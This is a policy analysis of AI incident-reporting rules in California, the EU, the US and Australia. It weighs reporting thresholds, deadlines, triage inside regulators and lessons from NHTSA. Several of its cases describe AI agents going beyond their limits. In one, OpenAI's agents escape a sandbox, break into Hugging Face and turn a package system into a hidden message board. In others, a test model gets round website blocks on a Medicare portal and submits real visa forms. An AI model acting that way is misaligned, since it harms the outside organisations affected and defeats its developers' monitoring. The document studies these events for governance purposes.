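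If OpenAI discovered the incident on 19 July, the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow would have expired on 22 July, the Code's five-day limit on 24 July and California's 15-day limit on 3 August. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public before any of these deadlines for reporting to a government, so shorter deadlines would have made little difference. The larger delays came before 19 July, when OpenAI did not act on the escape it saw in May and later took eight days to notice the attack.

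### Why California's law did not require a report

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached much the same view in July by comparing the attack with SB 53's definition, which New York and Illinois also use. An event meets the definition if it satisfies any one of four clauses, but the fourth clause has several parts that must all be true.

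| Clause | Hugging Face attack | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes death or injury | The agents took Hugging Face's code and hurt nobody. | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk coming true, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage | The financial damage was limited. | No |
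| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. | No |
| Deception: the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents got round the sandbox and turned a software package system into a secret message board. | Arguable |
| The deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it | OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not an attack on a real company. | Probably |
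| The deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The attack showed what such agents can do, but caused no harm on a catastrophic scale. | Doubtful |

Whether the agents deceived OpenAI depends on what counts as deception. Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may just have used every available means to complete their task. They wrote before OpenAI published its full report in August, and the message board makes the case for deception somewhat stronger, because OpenAI had tried to stop the agents from messaging one another. However, breaking a rule does not by itself show that the agents tried to hide what they had done.

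The last part is the hardest to satisfy. The agents' conduct fits one of SB 53's catastrophic risks, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the damage was far below the law's threshold. A lawyer for the state could argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face make harm on that scale more likely. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that almost every improvement in a model's abilities does the same. The law gives no figure for what counts as a material increase.

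The third clause would have been enough without its requirement of death or injury. Arnold and Llerena want laws to cover loss of control even when it harms nobody, though they warn that the term is hard to define. They would base reporting on what is likely to change officials' understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking ability or a failed safeguard. A report is meant to start an investigation, but under the present definition a developer may need to finish its own investigation before it can tell whether the law requires a report.

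Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report, it could have complied with something like this invented example:

> The incident took place from 11 to 13 July 2026. It qualifies because our models used deception to get around our controls, in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. During an internal security test, AI agents reached the internet and broke into another company's systems. The incident was associated with internal use.

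An official could not tell from this how secure the sandbox was, whether the instructions had encouraged the agents to break out, or whether OpenAI had seen earlier attempts. Arnold and Llerena list these among the facts officials would need, along with how OpenAI detected and stopped the attack and what it would change before restarting the tests. California's attorney general, rather than the office that receives incident reports, later subpoenaed OpenAI for more information.

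### Whether EU law required one

OpenAI told the European Commission about the attack before making it public, a Commission official confirmed in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes the briefing as voluntary, so it does not show that OpenAI was legally required to give early notice.

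It is uncertain whether the attack is reportable under the Act's own definition of a serious incident. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, so a duty to report would have to rest on fundamental rights or on serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the definition arguably doesn't cover the attack. They note that Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding. The Code sets a specific deadline for reporting such breaches, which is a stronger reason to expect a report from a company that has signed it.

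Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a later security incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes open-source software. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear on how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

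A similar attack could also fall outside the Act if it happened during research. Lawyers cited in The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) say the Act's research exemption covers testing. An internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's rules may not cover it. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not purely internal, so the AI Office probably has a firmer basis for asking questions. An attack carried out entirely by unreleased models would be harder to bring under the Act.

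The AI Office is acting before the legal question is settled. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. It also reported that the office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and formally requested more. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed that the office had sent requests but did not name the developers who received them. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

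Here, a company first reports to an authority (push disclosure), and the authority then demands more information (pull disclosure). An authority with the power to demand documents can use even a first report with little detail, as long as it receives one. But companies may be able to refuse its demands if the research exemption applies to testing.

Another weakness appears in the EU's draft guidance on reporting for high-risk systems, a separate duty from the one for general-purpose models. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft assumes a single system and a single event. The agents in the Hugging Face attack worked together over several days, so a form with space for only one system and one date would describe the attack poorly. The delay to the high-risk rules gives the Commission time to change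 the draft.

### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers that train and test AI agents. They were NIST, which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The document uses "super intelligence" to refer to AI systems of any capability. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order told agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence".

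The agencies define a control incident as one in which AI agents, without being instructed to, take significant actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. A control near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes both definitions and gives examples from outside computing, such as unauthorised payments or messages to outsiders.

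This definition has no minimum level of harm, and an event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. But it excludes cases in which an attacker told the agent what to do, for instance by planting instructions on a web page the agent read. A developer may need to study the records to rule this out, but it could send a provisional report in the meantime.

In voluntary incident practices, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask developers to meet any legal reporting duties, including those to CISA, and to share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also ask developers to preserve models and test environments as far as an investigation requires, and to check that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. NIST is still working out what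 AI incident reports should contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

The broadest American definition is therefore voluntary, and the binding state laws cover very little. California could connect the two, because SB 53 allows its Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose to follow that standard would then violate California law by breaking it. The October practices probably would not qualify, because they set no deadline and make reporting optional, but a later version could.

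### Visa applications on a live government site

Earlier in October, Anthropic disclosed an incident of the kind the practices describe. It had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

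Anthropic reported the episode to the government, along with other unintended actions by its models. Choosing whom to tell was unusually simple because the affected organisation was part of the government. The State Department could search its own records for the false applications, which an emergency office in California could not do.

The next table applies the rules to this case, both stages of the OpenAI incident, and the invented hospital whose model used a stored password. The October practices did not exist when the real events happened, so the last column shows how they would apply to similar events now.

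| Event | State laws | EU rules | October practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models reach the internet in May | Almost certainly not reportable | Probably not reportable | Control incident |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to California officials | Disputed | Control incident |
| A model submits visa forms to a live site | Almost certainly not reportable | Probably not reportable | Very likely a control incident |
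| A model uses an administrator's password at the hospital | Almost certainly not reportable | Possibly reportable, if it exposes patients' records | Control incident, though the practices are mainly for developers |

Soon after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. A task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one, so a developer that ignored the statement would probably risk losing political goodwill rather than being fined.

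"Immediately" also needs a starting point. On 18 July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic took 72 days to detect it and told the police in early October. SB 53 counts its 15 days from discovery, so a similar delay in detecting a reportable incident would not break the deadline, which gives developers little reason to look harder. OpenAI's delay in notifying Australia about its Medicare breach came after the company knew of the breach. Regulators can distinguish slow detection from slow reporting by asking for the dates of the event, its discovery and the first warning.

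### GovAI's proposals

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published its brief on incident reporting in September 2026. The first of its seven recommendations is that developers should have to report near misses. The escape in May shows why this could matter. If California had required a report within 15 days, OpenAI would have had to file by 10 June, 31 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Even if officials had done nothing with the report, someone at OpenAI would have had to describe the escape to a government and explain why the tests were continuing, and that alone might have led the company to stop them. OpenAI has since said that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

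GovAI also wants the rules to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would probably change more in Europe than in California, where SB 53 already covers models that a developer uses only internally. The Hugging Face attack fell outside that law mainly because it caused too little harm. In the EU, the research exemption could exclude such an event however much harm it caused.

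Another recommendation is that the law should specify which data developers must preserve. A company that deletes records of its agents' actions after 30 days could not have reconstructed the false police tip, which Anthropic found after 72 days. Keeping records longer increases storage costs and may mean retaining sensitive data, so the minimum period should depend on how long incidents usually take to discover, which appears to be months based on the few recent cases.

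GovAI also asks for more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI told it days later. If the agent cannot be traced, the victim cannot ask the right developer to stop the attack, and a regulator that hears from the victim does not know which developer to question.

GovAI would pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. These rules limit how others can use a report against the company that made it. SB 53 offers narrower protection. It exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which protects them from journalists and competitors, but its reporting section does not stop the attorney general from using them in court. A safe harbour would go too far if it also covered the incident itself, because a developer could then escape responsibility by reporting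 promptly.

GovAI's other recommendations cover what happens after a report. It wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, and it wants developers to plan repairs, prove they have made them and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

### The case for a narrow threshold

A lower threshold would produce many more reports, and most of them might be of little use. As a rough guide to the volume, OpenAI's 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra produced 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour. At that rate, a developer that ran ten million such tasks a year would have about 6,300 flags to report. If each flag took an hour to review and officials worked 1,700 hours a year, a single model from one company would require almost four full-time officials.

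But not every flag has to count as a near miss. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and estimates that the true number was above 80. At those rates, a regulator would receive about 90 to 240 reports a year. He has a commercial interest in publicising such incidents, and developers may find more when the law requires them to look. Still, requiring reports only when an agent leaves its authorised environment seems much more manageable than requiring them for any suspicious behaviour.

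Reporting duties can also discourage developers from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena support wider reporting, but they warn that companies have a reason to skip risk assessments or do them badly if the assessments are not legally required but trigger a duty to report. They propose setting minimum requirements for assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. Anonymity makes reporting safer for a company, but officials cannot ask follow-up questions if they don't know which company sent the report.

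A short deadline can take engineers away from containing an incident, and a hurried first account may be wrong. Where this is a risk, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a full report once the event is over. They think only a small share of incidents need a rapid response from the authorities, and that even an event like the Hugging Face attack might allow a more relaxed timetable. A relaxed timetable seems right for a report on the causes, but a notice that an attack may still be going on should arrive within hours, because it can help someone limit the damage.

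OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August, so critics of the industry are not the only ones pressing for change. Its support is weak evidence that broader rules would be cheap to follow, though, because a company of its size can absorb compliance costs more easily than a smaller competitor. The right reporting threshold also depends on how much a report has to contain. California's law requires four short answers, so an unnecessary report takes little work and the argument for a narrow threshold is weak. A duty to commission an outside investigation would justify a much higher threshold.

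### Models that only the developer uses

Besides reports of past incidents, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. These summaries matter because developers often have models more capable than any they sell, and may run them with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in its hacking tests.

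SB 53 requires a developer to send a summary of "any" assessment it makes, so a developer that made fewer assessments would have less to send. The developer must also publish a framework that explains how it handles risks from internal use. This somewhat limits its freedom to make fewer assessments, but the developer writes the framework itself.

The office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot request them. Another part of the law lets officials forward incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention these summaries. A Californian official who read about a serious national security risk in a summary might therefore have no clear authority to send it to the federal government. Arnold and Llerena criticise restrictions of this kind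 because federal agencies have more of the expertise and authority to act on such a risk.

Secrecy is easier to defend here than for most disclosures, since a description of an unreleased model's abilities and unrepaired safeguards would be useful to rivals and attackers. But it also means that no outsider can notice a missing fact, so the summary needs to be specific enough for an official to question it. An invented example might read:

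> From July to September, we used one unreleased model for software engineering and security tests. It is better at hacking than any model we sell. During the security tests, we switched off the safeguards that block attacks. Agents left the test environment three times, up from once the previous quarter, and in one case reached another company's systems. We have since removed all internet access from these tests. We do not know whether the model would behave the same way during ordinary engineering work, where 400 of our staff use it and it can still reach the internet.

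An official with no training in AI could see that escapes had risen from one to three and that the main remaining danger was in ordinary engineering work. She could ask the developer for the records of all three escapes and ask why 400 people were still using the model with internet access.

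## Receiving, sorting and acting on reports inside the regulator

An official can question a developer about its summary only if the summary reaches her and she has time to read it. California's reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, tells the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but it sets no deadline for the review and does not require a reply. A regulator in that position has to design the receiving side itself. It could handle each report in seven steps:

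1. Staff the point of contact. The post needs a deputy and night cover, because a message to an unwatched inbox can go unread, as an email about the Medicare breach in Australia did.
2. Acknowledge the report. An automatic reply confirms only that a server received it. A person should reply with a reference number and the name of the official in charge.
3. Triage it, which means sorting by urgency and importance before anyone reads it in full. The sorter asks whether the harm could still be spreading, whom it could reach next and whether the behaviour is new.
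4. Give it to someone who understands the technology.
5. Send questions back, with a date for the answers.
6. Decide whether to investigate, warn others, keep watching or close the case, and write down why.
7. Tell the reporter what the regulator decided, and tell the public as much as is safe.

### How a road-safety regulator missed a fatal defect

The best-documented failure of such a process is at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. In 2014 General Motors began recalling 8.7 million vehicles because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position on the road, shutting off the engine and disabling the air bags. The defect has been linked to more than 110 deaths. NHTSA had been receiving reports of it since 2003, and the Secretary of Transportation asked for an audit of how the agency had handled them. The department's Office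 of Inspector General published the audit as *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015).

A single NHTSA employee triaged all of the nearly 78,000 complaints the agency received in 2014, or about 330 per working day. He spent half his time on other duties, which left four hours a day for screening, or about 44 seconds per complaint. He passed roughly 10% to eight specialist screeners and set the rest aside.

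He passed on even fewer complaints about the General Motors cars. NHTSA received 926 complaints about the affected models between 2013, when screeners had to start recording their reasons, and the recall. He forwarded 27, or 3%. Eleven of those alleged that front air bags had failed to open, and the specialists dropped all 11 because they saw no trend or only a minimal hazard. Picking 10% of the complaints at random would have sent the specialists about 93. Many of the 926 probably concerned unrelated faults, so the low rate does not prove he misjudged them. But his sorting did not favour the complaints that mattered most.

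Manufacturers also had to send NHTSA "early-warning" data every quarter, including counts of complaints and warranty claims, and reports from the field. They sorted these under 24 codes, although an average car may have more than 15,000 components. General Motors filed reports of the same switch problem under "engine", "electrical" and "steering", so anyone searching one code would have seen only part of the pattern. In 2012 the company started using a newer Word format that NHTSA's filtering software could not read, and nobody noticed until after the recall. Before the recall, staff reviewed only one of 13 later field reports that may have concerned the switch.

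Some reports reached people who did not understand them. In 2007 General Motors gave NHTSA a Wisconsin police report on a fatal crash, which concluded that the ignition switch had probably turned and stopped the air bags from deploying. The police had found five complaints on NHTSA's own website about switches turning off in the same model. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report, but neither recorded the link between the switch and the air bags. The agency's crash investigators had suggested the same link that April, but the defects office never reviewed their findings. Three of the screeners assigned to air bags had no training in them, and the staff who interpreted the statistical tests had no training in statistics.

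The office also asked manufacturers few questions. It could compel them to supply information before opening an investigation, but three screeners did not know this. As the workload grew, its requests for the documents behind manufacturers' figures fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four a year in 2010–2014.

In November 2007 a panel considered investigating the air-bag failures and declined without recording why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had blamed the failures on unworn seatbelts and on the cars having left the road. The screener assigned to keep watching the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over the task. In 2013 the office turned down 32 of 56 proposals to investigate cars and light trucks, and for 18 of those 32 it again recorded no reason. Screeners had to guess what their managers wanted. One did not propose investigating a fault that made hoods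 fly open during driving, because earlier proposals about hood latches had been unsuccessful.

The auditors already knew which defect to look for. NHTSA replied that over the previous decade its small staff had carried out 1,060 investigations that led to 1,889 recalls. The audit also did not examine whether General Motors had told the agency everything it knew. But the agency was still wrong to leave files unread and stop monitoring, since either lapse could have hidden any defect.

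### What later audits found

By November 2016 NHTSA had completed 12 of the audit's 17 recommendations, according to a letter from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016). Some of the fixes were simple. Investigators now had six weeks to decide whether to open a case, after which the matter went automatically onto the panel's agenda. If a screener left, a manager had to reassign the problems that screener had been watching. Complainants could now attach photographs and police reports.

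The early-warning data were harder to fix. The auditors had asked NHTSA to work out which test scores pointed to a real defect rather than chance, but the agency concluded that its data could not support a rule for telling them apart. An AI regulator that collects quarterly figures without agreed definitions could have the same problem. NHTSA had also written a training plan but not carried it out, according to an audit earlier that year by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016).

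Problems persisted after the agency reorganised the office and modernised its data systems. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) made 12 further recommendations. Of the 27 investigations it sampled from 2018 and 2019, 26 missed the agency's time targets, Global News reported. Automotive Report's *Audit finds National Highway Traffic Safety Administration auto safety defect probes take too long* reports that 22 of 24 investigation files lacked documents, and that staff had not followed the procedures for assessing risk in any of the eight cases sampled from 2021. A July 2025 audit found inadequate procedures in the crash investigation programme, and its three recommendations were still open in January 2026, according to FreightWaves' *OIG report flags ongoing safety challenges for DOT in highway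 safety* (2026).

These audits covered different parts of the agency, so they do not show whether its complaint screening improved or worsened overall. But they suggest that getting busy staff to follow a procedure for a decade is much harder than writing it.

### How much sorting can recover

Suppose a regulator's experts can read 40 reports a month in full. The figures below are illustrative.

| Reports received | Serious ones | How officials choose which 40 to read | Serious reports read, on average |
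|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | They read everything | 2 |
| 400 | 3 | At random | 0.3 |
| 400 | 3 | From those flagged by a rule that catches 80% of serious reports and 10% of the rest | 2.3 |
| 400 | 3 | The same, but the rule also flags 20% of the rest | 1.2 |

The second regulator has received more serious reports than the first but will probably read none of them. Each of its three serious reports has a one in ten chance of being read, so it will read 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 of them on average, and the chance that it reads at least one is about 27%.

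In the third row, the rule flags 2.4 serious reports on average (80% of 3) and 39.7 others (10% of 397). Experts have time for 40 of these 42.1 reports, so they read 95% of them, including about 2.3 serious ones. A fairly crude rule therefore lets experts read most of the serious reports they would otherwise have missed because of the volume. In the last row, the rule flags just as many serious reports but twice as many others, so experts read only half as many serious ones.

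Sorting also takes time. If the same experts spend three minutes sorting each report, sorting all 400 takes 20 of their 40 hours. If a full reading takes an hour, they can then read only 20 reports, and the 2.3 falls to about 1.1. A junior official or software could do the first sort instead, provided that someone checks for reports the software cannot open.

In an average month, the rule still leaves about 358 reports unflagged, 0.6 of them serious, so an official doing spot checks would have to read roughly 600 unflagged reports to find a serious one. It would take less work to test the rule on old reports that turned out to be serious, using the text as it stood before anyone knew the outcome. NHTSA could have done this with the Wisconsin police report, and an AI regulator could use the first signs of the Hugging Face attack.

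### Why higher penalties can make reports less useful

Reports can multiply because the reporters fear being punished for silence. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled this for banks, which must tell the US government about transactions that might be money laundering. The model works as follows:

1. A bank examines a transaction and gets a signal that it is suspicious or ordinary. The signal is usually right but sometimes wrong.
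2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs it time and money. The report is too short to convey how suspicious the bank is.
3. The government chooses how hard to investigate, knowing only whether the bank filed a report.
4. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. A bank that reports an innocent customer pays nothing.

Once it has its signal, the bank files whenever the expected fine for silence exceeds the cost of a report:

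chance of laundering, given the signal × chance that the government proves it without a report × fine > cost of reporting

Suppose that 100 of a bank's 10,000 transactions are money laundering and that its signal is right 90% of the time. The bank finds 1,080 transactions suspicious: 90 of the 100 real cases and 990 of the 9,900 legal ones. A report costs $100, and the government proves 5% of unreported laundering. These numbers are invented, and the example omits the cost of examining transactions and assumes the government's effort is fixed.

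| Fine | What the bank reports | Reports | Share that are laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $24,000 | Nothing | 0 | None |
| $24,000 to about $1.8 million | Suspicious transactions | 1,080 | 8.3% |
| Above about $1.8 million | Everything | 10,000 | 1% |

An ordinary-looking transaction has only about a 0.1% chance of being laundering. But once the fine for failing to report laundering passes $1.8 million, the expected fine for not reporting such a transaction is more than the $100 cost of a report. The bank therefore reports every transaction, and the government learns no more than it would from no reports at all. Takáts finds that society is then worse off than with no fines, because it also bears the cost of the useless reports.

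Takáts notes that US fines and reports had both risen over the previous decade while prosecutions fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered stayed stable. This fits the model, but a change in prosecutors' priorities could also explain the fall in prosecutions. Other evidence suggests that closer supervision need not dilute reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. An inspector can look at how a bank decides what to report, whereas the fines in the model punish only failures to report.

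Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. A fee would make little sense for AI near misses, because regulators want to hear about them. A better fix would change the second step of the model by letting developers explain how serious they think an event is and why. California's short form is close to the kind of report that causes the problem. A frightened developer could still mark everything as urgent, so officials would need to compare its ratings with what they later found.

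Over-reporting is probably not a problem in California yet, because the state's reporting threshold excludes almost every incident known so far. It could become one if lawmakers both widened the definition of a reportable incident and raised the penalties without paying for more people to read the reports.

### Who reads AI reports now

It is hard to find out how many people read AI incident reports at any of the bodies that receive them. In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. At least one of its employees has studied SB 53, the new law, closely. Michael Chen worked on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, while at the University of Oxford, and has since joined the office.

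Ziosi and colleagues list triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also want the state to improve its ability to evaluate AI and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The NHTSA audit found that screeners came to treat past refusals as the rule, which suggests making the triage choices before reports pile up.

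The law requires the office to review what frontier developers send, but provides only that it "may" review reports from the public. Reviewing a report from a victim such as Hugging Face would presumably be optional, even though Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had noticed it. NHTSA relied mainly on complaints from the public to find defects. The office should probably triage reports from organisations affected by an AI system in the same way as those from developers.

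The office may also lack the power to get answers, because the reporting section lets a developer amend its report when it learns more but gives the office no explicit power to require an amendment. The office can forward reports, so it could arrange in advance for specialists at other agencies to read the difficult ones.

Another California regulator, the state's workplace-safety agency, has too few investigators. Its criminal investigations bureau can handle only part of the 2,300 to 2,800 cases within its remit each year. National Law Review's *Understanding California AB 2321, Part 3* reports that the 2026–27 budget gives the bureau about $2.3 million and 14 more posts to reduce its backlog. A new law widens the bureau's duties from January 2027, so some of the new money and staff may go to extra cases.

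The EU's AI Office has stronger powers to get answers. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, calls this kind of arrangement "qualified transparency", in which companies keep their secrets from the public but disclose them to a trusted body. It works only if that body has technical and legal expertise, is impartial and can enforce the rules. Söderlund thinks the AI Act provides for all three, but expects difficulty for national authorities, which must oversee a very wide range of systems, many of them hard for anyone to interpret. Among the American recipients, NIST and the NSA probably have the most technical expertise, but reporting to them is voluntary.

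### California's first annual report

California's Office of Emergency Services must send its first annual report on critical safety incidents to the legislature and the governor by 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report must combine and anonymise the information, and leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Anonymity will be difficult because there are so few frontier developers that readers could match even a vague description to a news story.

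The report covers only incidents that the office has reviewed, so a warning from the public that nobody opened need not appear in it. A total of zero would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing serious had happened, that developers had missed it, or that events like the Hugging Face attack had fallen below the threshold. The law does not appear to stop the office from describing its own work as well. An invented example might read:

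> This year we received 3 reports from developers and 41 from the public. We read all 3 developer reports within two days and sent questions on 2. We read 12 of the public reports and passed 1 to the attorney general. One of our staff has experience testing AI models.

A legislator could use this to ask what was in the other 29 reports and whether the office needed a second specialist to read them.

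## Warning operators and organisations that an AI system has affected

When an AI agent has entered an organisation's systems, that organisation can often limit the damage sooner than any regulator. Once it knows about the intrusion, it can close the security gap, save its logs and check what else the agent touched. In 2026 OpenAI took 83 days to tell an Australian government agency about such an intrusion, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

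### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and a website where researchers look up aggregate Medicare statistics. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. The model's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). When the website blocked some of the model's requests, it found a way round the blocks.

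Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the minister for government services tabled in parliament in November. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. Officials have also dated the intrusion to 18 June, which was still the date in California.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
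| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent fails to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then enters the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion internally, after a review of past test and training runs. |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. |
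| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox. |
| 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the vulnerability is real. |
| 15 September | Staff confirm it, and the agency tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre. |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of it. |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it. |

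Most of the delay came before the email.

| Interval | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion to OpenAI's internal record | 54 days | OpenAI, by monitoring its tests as they ran. Services Australia might also have noticed the agent's commands on its server. |
| Internal record to email | 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading | 35.5 hours | OpenAI, by telephoning, or Services Australia, by watching the inbox at night |
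| First reading to confirmation | 4 days, including a weekend | Services Australia |
| Confirmation to the prime minister's office | About 4 days | Services Australia and the cyber security officials it had told |

The process took 92 days, and OpenAI sent nothing for the first 83. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Albanese called both the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable. Using the mailbox added only a day and a half.

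The wording of the email may have caused more delay. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia spent its first working days checking whether the vulnerability existed. If OpenAI had reported an intrusion, staff would have had more reason to ask first what the intruder had taken and whether it was still there. The email did say that a model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file on the server. But someone sorting tip-offs could easily have mistaken this for a security researcher's proof that a flaw was real.

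OpenAI's choice of address is easier to defend than its timing. Services Australia had set up the inbox for reports of security problems, and researchers who find a flaw in someone else's website normally write to that kind of address. In the email, OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of certain problems, such as access to patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

### OpenAI's explanation

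OpenAI said it spent the 29 days between its internal record and the email "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is worthwhile, because a false alarm wastes the recipient's time and makes the next warning less credible. But once Services Australia started checking, it needed only two working days to confirm the flaw in its own system. If OpenAI had sent a provisional notice in mid-August, both organisations could have investigated at the same time.

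OpenAI can move faster than this, since it told Hugging Face about the July attack a day after detecting it. An eight-week-old intrusion may have seemed less urgent, but the flaw was still there in September, so anyone else who found it in the meantime could have used it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said staff had seen the matter as technical and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. In retrospect, Kwon thought OpenAI should have gone directly to government officials. It had the contacts to do so. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory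 AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is not clear whether Altman knew about the intrusion at the time.

Kwon also said that OpenAI had begun reporting data security incidents immediately. That would remove most of the 29-day delay but none of the 54-day delay. He described a system for intervening at once when OpenAI finds that its agents can take unauthorised actions. If that system operates during tests, it could do more to reduce the 54-day delay.

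### Australia's response

The government ordered a rapid review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered what AI companies should have to report and how reports should move between government agencies. On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It did not publish the findings, so outsiders cannot see how the reviewers divided responsibility for the delay.

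CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia would make immediate reporting mandatory. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review recommends only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This would include reports of misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions) and of cyber incidents caused by AI agents. Ministers went further on the same day, announcing that they would legislate to require frontier developers to notify the government rapidly, with a new regulator to enforce the requirement. They plan to introduce the bill in 2027.

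The Australian law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has yet to define an incident or specify what "rapidly" means. Until a law passes, companies decide whether to disclose intrusions by their agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome a legal duty, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

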